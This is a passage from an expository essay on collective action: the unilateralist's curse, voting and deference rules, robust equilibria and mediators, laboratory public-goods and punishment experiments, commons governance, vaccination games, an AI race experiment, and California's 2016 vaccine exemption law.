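| Who decides | Harmful step (−1) goes ahead | Good step (+1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One agent, chosen in advance | 16% | 16% |
| A majority | 3% | 3% |
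| All must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Majority voting does well in both columns because a wrong decision requires three separate errors. Freedom to act alone is still valuable where most steps are good, because someone will almost always take a good step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives an example: if a single state found a way to make advanced AI do what people intend and shared it, other states would probably adopt it. By contrast, a group that fears an irreversible disaster might reasonably insist on unanimity and accept that it will lose some good projects.

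Economists have generally found that unanimity is a poor rule for pooling what committee members know. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* identifies an exception when members personally gain or lose from how they vote. Under majority rule, such members can free-ride by voting to suit themselves and hoping that the others will get the decision right. Unanimity makes this harder because it gives every member an equal share of the responsibility.

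### Talking, correcting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" for groups whose members all act for the common good and can each act, or block action, alone. Under this principle, each member should become less likely to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They described three ways to do this.

Agents can share their data and reasoning. If five agents averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would take the harmful step only 1.3% of the time. But communication takes time and effort, and the agents may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing information is the dangerous step. If scientists accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, they could not consult widely about whether to publish without spreading the news. People also often still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

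An agent can instead correct her own estimate without talking to anyone. Her decision changes the outcome only if everyone else has held back, and their holding back is evidence that the step is worse than she thinks. Suppose the true values of possible steps and the errors in agents' estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should then act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four agents only if it is above 1. In the two-agent case, an agent whose estimate is exactly 0.54 should expect a true value of 0.27 on her own evidence, because half of the variation in estimates is error. If the other agent has held back, that agent's estimate must be below 0.54, and taking this into account lowers the first agent's expectation to zero.

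This correction works well in theory. With four agents, it reduces the chance that someone takes the harmful step from 50% to 9%. But it also makes the group miss a good step worth +1 about 6% of the time, which would otherwise almost never happen.

Bostrom and colleagues nevertheless doubted that the method was practical. People are only roughly like perfectly rational reasoners and can calculate far less. The value of a real project is seldom a single number that they can adjust. The method also requires them to know or guess how many others could act.

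Laboratory experiments support these doubts. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa 2023) describes one in which a participant and two computer programs vote on the colour of a ball drawn at random from a jar of seven red and three blue balls. The participant wins a prize if the majority is right. One program always votes red, and the other always votes for the true colour. The participant's vote therefore matters only when the programs disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue, so she should always vote blue. Only about 15% of participants did. In a similar experiment that let people see the programs' votes first, about three-quarters chose correctly when their vote was decisive. Only 20% of the same people chose correctly when they went back to voting without this information.

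*Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse* (Louis, 2025) tested a situation closer to the unilateralist's. Participants sampled one apple from a barrel, then accepted or rejected the barrel, but they could get it only if a first player had rejected it. The first player was a computer that rejected the barrel only after drawing a bad apple, which proved that the barrel was bad. Participants should therefore always have rejected it, and about a third did. Another third did so only when they could see the first player's decision, and the rest followed their own sample.

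A government or a large laboratory may do better than a participant in an experiment because it has more time and better advisers. A simple prompt may also help. In the voting experiment, the share of participants who voted correctly rose from 15% to 54% when experimenters told them that their vote would count only if the programs disagreed. A safety committee could similarly ask a researcher to suppose that every comparable laboratory had already considered her experiment and decided against it.

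Even if most people learned to correct themselves, the few who didn't would still raise the risk of a harmful step. If three of the four agents apply the higher threshold and the fourth acts on her first estimate, that risk is 21% instead of 9%.

In the last of Bostrom and colleagues' remedies, agents keep their opinions but let someone else decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." Almost any agreed decision-maker would remove the group's bias towards action, even if the rule were that only the tallest agent may decide, although the group would still be exposed to that agent's errors. More plausibly, agents can defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different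 organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Deference has its own problems. A national law can recreate the curse among countries, since the country that judges a technology most favourably is the most likely to permit it. A vote among those able to act may also be skewed, because people who thought the technology dangerous may never have developed it, and because the vote leaves out millions of others who may have to live with the result.

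A vote also restrains only those who respect it. If five countries hold a majority vote, but one of them will go ahead whenever it privately thinks the step is good, the chance that a harmful step is taken rises from 3% to 17%. Enforcement therefore helps in the model, since one well-meaning country that trusts its own judgement over the vote undoes most of the benefit. But enforcement does not improve the decision itself, and a regulator who decides alone and judges no better than anyone else will approve the harmful step 16% of the time.

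### Is the curse always bad?

Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the principle of conformity, also raised the most awkward objection to it. They admitted that it was "not at all clear" that following the principle throughout history would have made things better, because much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom existing institutions tried to suppress. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) wrote more bluntly that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, an implication they called "embarrassing for our argumentation".

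They offered several replies. People may remember successful mavericks better than those who did harm. The curse may also have offset an opposite bias, if scholars of past ages deferred too much to authority. In the 2013 version they added that humanity may have been lucky. If the outcomes of many separate discoveries were closely linked, their benefits amount to one lucky bet on science rather than a long series of winning bets.

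These explanations lead to different advice for the present. If past unilateralists were lucky, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting excessive deference, adopting the principle helps only where that deference has faded. Bostrom and colleagues thought it had faded in science, where honours now go to those who are original and first. But other pressures to conform remain strong. Employers and governments still punish dissenters, people are loyal to friends and colleagues, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. Where such pressures already stop most people from acting alone, a general rule against doing so would worsen the bias towards conformity. It may be wiser to argue for caution by pointing to the particular dangers of a step.

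The model also assumes that everyone has the same conception of the common good. When people's values differ, the person who acts alone may not be the most mistaken one. An official who wants to expose wrongdoing would probably lose a vote among colleagues who took part in it. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that the vote, real or imagined, could include outsiders, such as the public. That gives a more acceptable answer in such cases, but the principle then gives no definite advice until somebody has decided who gets a vote. Conformity can also help the wrong people. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that society is better off if the bosses of a criminal cartel find it hard to defer to one another.

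It is also hard to comply in action while thinking freely. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models scientists who prefer to do what their colleagues do. This preference generally made their community less successful, and in some networks it left groups permanently divided in both belief and practice. Scientists learn partly by trying things, so if they all act alike they have less to learn from. The opinions of people who have copied one another are also much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions, which undermines the case for deferring to a majority.

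Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the AI race model, accepted the mathematics but questioned how often it matters. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016), he argued that existing institutions often handle the problem already, so individuals can be bold where an institution will catch their mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on for further testing, even if competitors might have dropped it, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such dangers. Markets similarly benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, although most of these ideas fail.

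Armstrong thought the curse was most serious where no such institution exists or where it is likely to fail. The first case is a small chance of an extreme disaster, such as the escape of a flu virus that researchers have made more dangerous. Such disasters are so rare that societies prepare for them badly, and experts, who have little data, reach very different conclusions. The second is a poorly regulated area, such as pollution in the 1920s, when leaded petrol came onto the market. The third is a new technology that one large company can give to a huge number of people before any regulator responds. Armstrong considered future AI an example of all three.

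### Equilibria that survive unpredictable players

The agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model are trying to help, and the size of their typical error is known. People who design rules often know less about the participants. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Halpern (2008) explains that people may behave unexpectedly because they are irrational, misunderstand the situation, depend on a faulty computer or want something that nobody anticipated. Unexpected behaviour can also be generous. In the file-sharing network Gnutella, self-interested users would have shared nothing, and almost 70% of users did share nothing, but the most active 1% of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses.

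A Nash equilibrium gives little protection against such behaviour, because its definition assumes that everyone else acts as expected. Halpern and his colleagues therefore defined a stricter standard, (*k*,*t*)-robustness, which requires an equilibrium to be both *k*-resilient and *t*-immune. An equilibrium is *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players can gain by deviating together, and *t*-immune if nothing that up to *t* players do can make the others worse off. The *k* players resemble Kant's intelligent devils, and the *t* players include the careless and confused people whom his argument left out.

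Halpern illustrates the difference with a negotiation. If everyone stays at the bargaining table, each person gets a payoff of 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is resilient against a coalition of any size, because nobody can get more than 2. But it is not immune to even one unpredictable person, because if that person leaves, all the others get 0.

The possibility of such a departure can make sensible people leave too. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of leaving for no good reason. In a group of five, there is an 81% chance that the other four all stay, so staying is worth 1.63 on average and leaving is worth 1. In a group of fifteen, the chance that the other fourteen all stay is only 49%, so staying is worth 0.98 on average and a self-interested person does better to leave.

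This game does have a robust equilibrium, in which everyone leaves. Each person then gets 1 whatever a few unpredictable players do, and a coalition gains nothing by staying unless everyone stays. But each person gets only half of what they would have had if everyone had stayed. Other games may have no robust equilibrium at all. Measles vaccination is less fragile than these games, because a population whose coverage is well above the herd immunity threshold can keep its herd immunity even if some people unexpectedly refuse.

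### Doing without a mediator

In some games, a robust equilibrium becomes possible if the players can use a mediator, a trusted third party who exchanges messages with them. Halpern's example is Byzantine agreement, a standard problem in computer science. A general and a number of soldiers must decide whether to attack or retreat, and up to *t* of them may be traitors. All the loyal ones must make the same decision, and if the general is loyal, they must follow the general's decision. With a mediator this is trivial, because the general sends an order to the mediator, who passes it on to all the soldiers. A treacherous general cannot divide the army, because all the soldiers hear the same order.

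Without a mediator, the soldiers have to tell each other what orders they received. Suppose there are a general and two soldiers. The first soldier hears "attack" from the general, but the second reports that the general told him to retreat. Either the general gave two different orders or the second soldier is lying, and the first soldier cannot tell which. Halpern (2008) explains in *Computer Science and Game Theory* that agreement is possible under these conditions only if fewer than a third of the participants are traitors.

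A similar limit applies to mediators in general. If *n* is the number of players, they can replace any mediator by talking among themselves, and keep a (*k*,*t*)-robust equilibrium, as long as

*n* > 3(*k* + *t*).

A group of ten players guarding against one selfish deviator (*k* = 1) can do without the mediator if two others may behave unpredictably, because 3 × (1 + 2) is 9, which is less than 10. If three others may behave unpredictably, 3 × (1 + 3) is 12, which is more than 10, and the group cannot always do without the mediator. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) proved in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* that some games below the limit need a mediator, but other games of the same size may not.

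Groups can manage with fewer members if they have more to rely on than private conversation. For one selfish deviator and three unpredictable players, Abraham and colleagues' conditions give these minimum sizes:

| What the players can rely on | Condition | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 13 |
| Knowledge of one another's aims, and a way to punish deviation | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 12 |
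| Cryptography | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 11 |
| Announcements that everyone hears | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 9 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of digital keys | *n* > *k* + *t* | 5 |

In the last three rows, the replacement is not quite perfect because a player might still gain a very small amount by deviating. The punishment in the second row is something the remaining players can do that leaves everyone worse off than if nobody had deviated.

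The biggest saving comes from the directory of keys, which lets each player verify who sent a message. But the players have to trust whoever runs the directory, and Abraham and colleagues accept that this only moves the trust from the mediator to the directory. They also acknowledge that three companies in a negotiation could hire an auditing firm as their mediator. The results are more useful on the internet, where groups form and change too quickly to find a mediator everyone trusts.

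Delays make a mediator harder to replace. If messages can arrive arbitrarily late, players cannot tell whether someone who is silent has dropped out or is just slow. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, proved that a group must then have more than 4(*k* + *t*) members to do without a mediator, where *k* is the number of selfish deviators and *t* the number of unpredictable players it expects. Ten players are enough for one of each, but a second unpredictable player would raise the minimum to thirteen. Independent organisations that answer one another's letters without a deadline are closer to this case than to the one without delays.

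The mediator in these theorems has no interests of its own and does not compel anyone. It passes on information and advice according to a rule that everyone knows, and the players then choose their own moves, with the same rewards as before. The theorems therefore support coordination bodies more directly than mandates. They also assume that the mediator is honest, and Hume's maxim is a warning against that kind of assumption.

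Such a mediator could not save the negotiation, because it could not stop anyone from walking out. The group would have to change the rules. It could fine people who leave, though that might not restrain someone who leaves by mistake or on impulse. Or it could allow the remaining members to conclude the deal on their own, so that they would no longer lose everything when someone left unexpectedly.

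## Laboratory experiments on sanctions, norms and chosen rules

Changing rules helps only if people respond as intended. Economists test this by having volunteers play games for money, most often a public goods game. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) used a version with four players who sit at computers and do not know who else is in their group. Each player receives 20 tokens, decides how many to put into a group project, and keeps the rest. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whether or not they contributed.

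A contributed token therefore earns 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it up. If players contribute either everything or nothing, they earn these amounts:

| Number who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A player earns 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by contributing them, whatever the others do. But each player earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes all 20, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

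Purely selfish players would contribute nothing from the start, but most real groups contribute something at first and then less as the game goes on. Herrmann and colleagues ran ten rounds of this game with students in sixteen cities. Average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen, and they declined over time in almost every city.

### Punishment by other players

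In a second set of games, Herrmann and colleagues let players see what each of the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the player being punished. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth keeps everything. If each contributor spends 2 tokens on punishing the free-rider, he loses 18 of his 44 tokens and ends the round with 26, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing everything.

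A selfish player would leave the cost of punishment to the other two contributors, which is called second-order free-riding, but many people pay it anyway. Herrmann and colleagues took their design from a 2002 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which students played six rounds without punishment and six with it. Contributions fell when players could not punish and rose quickly when they could. The groups changed after every round and nobody met the same player twice, so a punisher gained nothing if a free-rider then contributed more. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment and attributed it to negative feelings about free-riders.

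Most of the early evidence came from the United States and Western Europe, where punishment always raised cooperation in games that kept the same groups together. Herrmann and colleagues studied 1,120 students from a much wider range of countries and found large differences. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
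|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in eleven of the sixteen cities and made no clear difference in the other five. It failed mainly where players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. This occurred in every city, and in some, players treated cooperators as harshly as free-riders. Revenge probably explains much of it, since players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. They could not see who had punished them but could guess it was the high contributors.

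Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law is weak and where more people think that tax evasion and fare-dodging can be justified. This is a correlation across sixteen groups of students, so it cannot establish causation. But if the pattern holds generally, peer punishment is a poor substitute for courts and police, because it works worst in the places where they are weakest.

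### Choosing to live under sanctions

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), let players choose whether to join a community that allowed punishment, a choice that Herrmann and colleagues' players did not have. Eighty-four participants played thirty rounds in seven groups of twelve. At the start of each round, every player joined either a community with sanctions or one without, and then played a public goods game with those who had made the same choice. The computer multiplied their contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally. Members of the community with sanctions could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the player punished.

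Only 37% of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round. Avoiding sanctions made sense in the early rounds, when players earned an average of 36.7 tokens with them and 42.6 without. By the last round, 93% had chosen sanctions. These players contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the highest possible average of 52. The few who remained in the community without sanctions contributed 3.2 tokens and earned 41.9.

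Comparing the two communities exaggerates the effect of sanctions if the least cooperative people stayed in the one without them. But this self-selection cannot explain the whole difference, because contributions in the community with sanctions stayed high even after most of the people who had at first avoided it had joined.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. Five of the seven laboratories met every condition the researchers had set in advance for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64% of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the community with sanctions did not earn significantly more than the one without in that round. Valencia met the conditions, but players in its community with sanctions contributed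 only about 11 tokens.

Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against applying their results to places with different cultural traditions. They mention a similar experiment in Turkey that supported the original findings, although students in Istanbul in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment had contributed only 7.1 tokens when punishment was allowed. People may use punishment better when they have chosen to live under it, or the option to reward others may have helped, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to tell.

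A sanctioning community also needs some cooperative people to start it. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) used one public goods game to sort participants into cooperative and uncooperative groups. The groups then played repeatedly under an institution with rules about contributions, monitoring, rewards and punishments. When the experimenters imposed the rules and set high punishments, even the uncooperative groups generally obeyed and contributed a lot. When the groups could vote to change the rules, the uncooperative ones did not reach this level of cooperation, because they did not vote for the rules that produced it. This supports Parfit's view that somebody may have to act unselfishly before an institution can exist, against Kant's view that intelligent devils could found a state.

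### Peers, authorities and common funds

A mandate usually has an official enforcer. Giving one person the sole power to punish should prevent feuds, and someone outside the group's quarrels has less reason to punish cooperators. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, tested whether this is enough to raise cooperation. In Bonn, 240 students played thirty rounds in groups of five. Four members could contribute to a project, while the fifth, the authority, shared in the returns but could not contribute. In half of the groups the four contributors could punish one another, and in the other half only the authority could punish. The experimenters chose the authority at random and kept the total cost and force of punishment the same.

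When everyone had accurate information, contributors punished some people who had given more than the group's average, while authorities showed no such tendency. Yet contributions did not differ significantly between the two systems. Most were already close to the maximum of 20 tokens, so neither system could raise them much further. Eight groups in each condition may also have been too few to detect a modest difference.

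Fischer and colleagues also tested groups in which each report of a player's contribution had a 25% or 50% chance of being wrong. These errors lowered contributions under both systems, so a central enforcer did not make up for poor monitoring. When a quarter of the reports were wrong, groups with peer punishment punished much more in the first half of the game and contributed more in the second. They were not clearly better off overall, because punishment used up much of what cooperation produced.

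How the authority gets the job seems to matter more. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, punishment is generally more effective when it comes from peers than from a central authority, but an elected authority can do better than peers. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) compared elected and randomly chosen authorities in Uganda. According to Fischer and colleagues, both kinds punished in much the same way, but people cooperated more under authorities they had elected. The election apparently made people more willing to comply with similar penalties.

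The authority's incentives matter too. A review called *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders raised cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from the punishments. Hume's advice to assume that officials are knaves is therefore useful in designing their pay.

Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players create an authority. Their 350 participants played twenty rounds in groups of five. Punishment was weak at first, since a player had to spend one unit to take one unit from somebody else. In 27 of the groups, players could give some or all of their power to punish to others. If Anna gave all of hers to Ben, each unit Ben spent would take two from the player he punished, and Anna's punishments would have no effect. The experimenters paired each of these groups with another whose members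 gained and lost the same power in the same rounds but had no choice about it.

Cooperation rose slightly in groups where players transferred power voluntarily. It declined in the twin groups and in groups where everyone's power stayed equal. Cooperation grew in only 17 of the 27 voluntary groups. For most of the game, these 17 were no more willing to give up power than the other ten, but they were better at giving it to someone who reliably punished free-riders. Powerful players earned less than their group's average, so they did not do the job for profit.

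The experiment cannot separate the effect of consenting to an authority from the effect of choosing a suitable enforcer. The twin groups had not consented to their enforcer, but they also gave power to whoever occupied the matching seat, even if that person had no interest in punishing free-riders. The results therefore don't establish that people obey an authority only if they consented to it.

A group may settle on who will punish offenders without discussing it. In Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, one member of a group of four could steal half of what each of the others had. Any victim could pay to reverse the theft for everybody, and in the second half of the experiment the thief then also paid a penalty. Only one victim had to pay, so each had a reason to wait for another to do it. In some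 groups, reversing the theft was slightly cheaper for one victim, and the others mostly left it to that person. In the rounds with a penalty, the theft rate was 39% when all victims faced the same cost and 21% when one had a lower cost. Even when reversing a theft cost each victim more than it recovered, this small difference in cost reduced theft from 63% to 41%.

A common fund is another way to deal with second-order free-riding. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) gave groups of five two ways to punish free-riders. Players could pay €0.50 in advance for a "police" that fined every free-rider €1 for each person who had paid. Or they could wait to see who free-rode and pay €0.50 to fine that person €1 themselves. For ten rounds the groups rarely used either. The experimenters then extended the fines to people who contributed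 to the group's project but did not pay for punishment. After an initial adjustment, a majority paid for the police in 87.5% of rounds, on average, and punishment by individuals almost disappeared.

Once everyone pays for the police, any player who stops loses money. Stopping saves €0.50, but the other four players' payments result in a €4 fine, even when there are no free-riders left to catch. If everyone contributes, each player earns €1.05 per round when nobody pays for the police and €0.55 when everyone does. Earnings fell substantially once the fines also covered people who had not paid for the police. The size of the loss reflects the experiment's design, because Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the police expensive to find out whether players would prefer a stable arrangement to a profitable one. But the experiment shows that people can keep supporting an enforcement system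 after it has begun to cost them more than it is worth.

### Cooperation without a state

The best-known argument for coercion comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. In its example, herdsmen ruin a shared pasture by adding animals, for the same reason that Parfit's fishermen overfish the sea. Hardin thought only private property or government regulation could prevent this.

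Boyd and Richerson, in *Tragedy revisited* (2018), call this reasoning "clear and powerful, but wrong". Many village-scale societies have organised hundreds of people to build irrigation works or fight wars without police or courts. Among the Turkana, a herding people of East Africa, hundreds of warriors take part in cattle raids on other groups. A warrior could let the others take the risks, but the community punishes cowards and deserters, so it is in each warrior's own interest to obey the norm. Boyd and Richerson argue that such norms spread when successful groups attract imitators or conquer their neighbours. Cooperation within a group can also harm outsiders, in this case the owners of the cattle.

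The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as water. In an essay published alongside Boyd and Richerson's, Ruth Meinzen-Dick lists the principles that Ostrom found behind effective management:

- clearly defined boundaries
- rules that suit local needs, which the users help to make and outsiders respect
- monitoring
- graduated sanctions, which become heavier when someone breaks a rule repeatedly
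- a way to resolve disputes
- layers of governance that fit the resource

Communities that follow these principles have lasting rules and ways of applying them, so they have institutions. The Turkana have a norm and a penalty for breaking it. Such cases are good evidence that cooperation does not always need a state, but not that it can work without institutions. They also fit the laboratory results, in which people cooperated more when they had chosen their rules or enforcers.

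Penalties may matter less than Ostrom's list suggests. The historian Tine De Moor describes a study of thirty historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. Graduated sanctions were very rare in commons that lasted more than 200 years, and the longest-lived commons put the least effort into penalties. De Moor suggests that they relied more on meetings, where members learned why a rule was necessary and so were less inclined to break it. Causation could also run the other way, since members of a failing commons have more reason to write new penalties. Even the long-lived commons used some compulsion, since they required members to attend the meetings.

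Games played with people who share a resource in real life also suggest that communication helps, as do repeated dealings and a fair division of costs and benefits. Meinzen-Dick and her colleagues used one such game as a teaching tool in India. Players chose between crops that needed different amounts of water and saw how their choices affected a simulated underground reservoir. Communities that had played the game were significantly more likely than others to adopt real rules on groundwater. They did so voluntarily, using their better understanding to create an institution.

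This success is harder to extend to large groups. Governments and donors have spent millions of dollars setting up associations of water users, with limited results. Boyd and Richerson think the hardest problems are those, like climate change, that involve many societies with few shared norms or political institutions. They find the progress of the past century impressive but doubt that every problem can wait another century for a solution.

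### Vaccination games with human players

In a vaccination game, free-riders risk infection. *Herd immunity and a vaccination game* (Lim and Zhang, 2020) tested whether this risk is enough to deter free-riding. In Hong Kong, 384 students played twenty rounds of a version of Bauch and Earn's game, in groups of eight that changed every round. Each player started a round with 80 points and could spend 5 of them on a "shield" against "turning red". This wording largely kept people's real fears about vaccines out of the experiment. Players chose at the same time and without talking, but they knew exactly how the risk of infection depended on the number of shields. Lim and Zhang varied the harm from infection and the number of shields needed for herd immunity.

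| Points lost if infected | Shields needed | Average number bought | Rounds with herd immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 of 8 | 1.9 | 9% |
| 40 | 4 of 8 | 4.4 | 79% |
| 16 | 6 of 8 | 4.8 | 33% |
| 80 | 6 of 8 | 5.9 | 67% |

The mildest disease creates a collective action problem. If nobody buys a shield, each player has a 50% chance of losing 8 points, an average loss of 4, so a shield costing 5 is not worth buying to an individual player. The group then loses 32 points on average, although four shields, costing 20 points in total, would have protected everybody.

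Participants vaccinated much more when the disease was more harmful, as the theory predicts. Lim and Zhang concluded that a mandate is not necessary when each person's benefit from vaccination is large enough compared with its cost. They recommended subsidies, information campaigns and research into safer vaccines.

Their results also show the limits of this approach. Even when an infected player would lose all 80 points, groups failed to reach herd immunity in a third of rounds, whereas the equilibrium calculation predicted failure in only about 5%. The players had accurate information and a strong selfish reason to avoid infection. They had trouble partly with coordination, because no player could know whether enough others would buy shields. Telling them how many shields the group had already bought might have prevented some of these failures without compulsion.

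### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied competition for a prize. They recruited 338 people online and matched them in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize.

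A player who won or tied could also suffer a setback and lose all her earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which she had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect about 7 each. But if one player is always safe, the other can win by being unsafe once. She then faces a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points. Both players therefore do much better if both are safe than if both are unsafe, but each is strongly tempted to take a risk when the other is safe.

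Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. Neither prediction was correct, so they searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. Players who began the race unsafely also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

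The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. When the player who was behind had just been unsafe and her rival safe, the estimates pointed slightly in the opposite direction. Patterns that researchers find after their main predictions have failed are more likely to be due to chance, and Fernández Domingos and Han say these associations do not establish causes.

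If players do copy a rival's unsafe choices, one reckless or careless company could draw others into taking risks they would otherwise avoid. Stopping the first unsafe step could then prevent more harm than that step alone would cause. But the experiment had no regulator, and Fernández Domingos and Han leave tests of monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to future work. A setback in the experiment also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' race model harms every team.

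### Small stakes and short games

The advantage of a laboratory is control. Gross and colleagues could give two groups identical histories of power and let only one of them choose it, which no government could do with two cities. When many laboratories replicate a result, as they have with the move to communities with sanctions, the replications are good evidence that the mechanism exists and is strong enough to affect real people.

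The sums in these experiments are small. Fischer and colleagues' students earned about €14 for ninety minutes, and Lim and Zhang's earned about the same in US dollars. People may be more willing to punish a free-rider when it costs them a few cents than to report an employer and risk their job. Larger stakes increase the temptation to free-ride but also allow larger penalties, so it is hard to say which way the small sums distort the results.

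The length of a game can reverse its result. If Gürerk and colleagues had stopped after four rounds, they would have found that people earned more without sanctions. But even thirty rounds in an afternoon are too few to show whether resentment of a rule builds up over years, whether officials grow lazy or corrupt, or whether children adopt their parents' norms. By contrast, the commons that De Moor describes changed their rules repeatedly over centuries.

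Even in games without an authority, the experimenter serves as a powerful institution. The software reports contributions accurately, or with a known rate of error, and collects every fine. Players cannot hide what they did, refuse to pay, threaten the person who punished them or lobby for an exemption. Peer punishment would probably work less well where people have to monitor each other and enforce the fines themselves.

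Laboratory games are also better for studying selfishness and anger than carelessness. Experimenters explain the rules, often run practice rounds and show each decision on a screen, so players have little chance to overlook one.

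## School vaccine requirements: what happened when laws changed

Every US state requires children to be vaccinated against certain diseases, including measles, before they attend school or childcare. Parents hand in a vaccination record when they register a child, which is one of the few times anyone checks. If a dose is missing, they can take the child to get it, claim an exemption if the state offers one, or risk having the school turn the child away. The requirement reminds parents who have lost track of vaccinations and penalises those who would rather free-ride on other people's immunity.

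All states allow exemptions for medical reasons, such as a weakened immune system, and about 0.2% of kindergartners have a medical exemption. A nonmedical exemption lets a child attend school unvaccinated for religious or personal reasons. Only California, Connecticut, Maine, New York and West Virginia generally refuse religious exemptions, according to *The States Where Parents Can’t Claim Religious Vaccine Exemptions* (Robinson, 2026).

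When parents can get an exemption just by signing a form, a school vaccine requirement is weaker both as a reminder and as a penalty. Health officials in Michigan suspected that some parents who had forgotten a dose signed an exemption during the stress of registration because it was quicker than seeing a doctor. Exemptions are also concentrated in certain places. In 2015, the average nonmedical exemption rate among kindergartners across California's counties was 3.1%, but one county had a rate of 21.9%.

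### California's 2016 law

After a measles outbreak linked to Disneyland, California ended nonmedical exemptions in July 2016. The share of kindergartners with all their required vaccines rose from 92.8% in 2015–16 to 95.1% in 2017–18. It might have risen anyway, because the outbreak was national news. To attribute the increase to the law, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it.

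Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues (2019), in *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions*, produced that estimate in two ways. The first, synthetic control, compares California with a weighted average of several states, because no single state is similar enough. A computer searches for a mix, perhaps 40% of one state, 35% of another and 25% of a third, whose average matched California's in the years before the law. The average for this "synthetic California" in later years serves as the estimate of what would have happened without the law. Nyathi and colleagues had data on 45 states from 2011 to 2017 and built a separate synthetic California for each outcome, mostly from three to five states.

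Their other method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in coverage instead of levels. Suppose coverage rises from 92% to 95% in California's counties while it falls from 94% to 93% in counties elsewhere. California's change is +3 percentage points and the others' is −1, so the estimated effect is 4 points. This assumes that coverage would have changed by the same amount in both groups if California had not changed its law. Researchers can check whether the groups had similar trends in earlier years, but not whether those trends would have stayed similar. Nyathi and colleagues applied the method to counties in California and 16 other states.

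| Estimated effect of the law, in percentage points | State analysis | County analysis |
|---|---|---|
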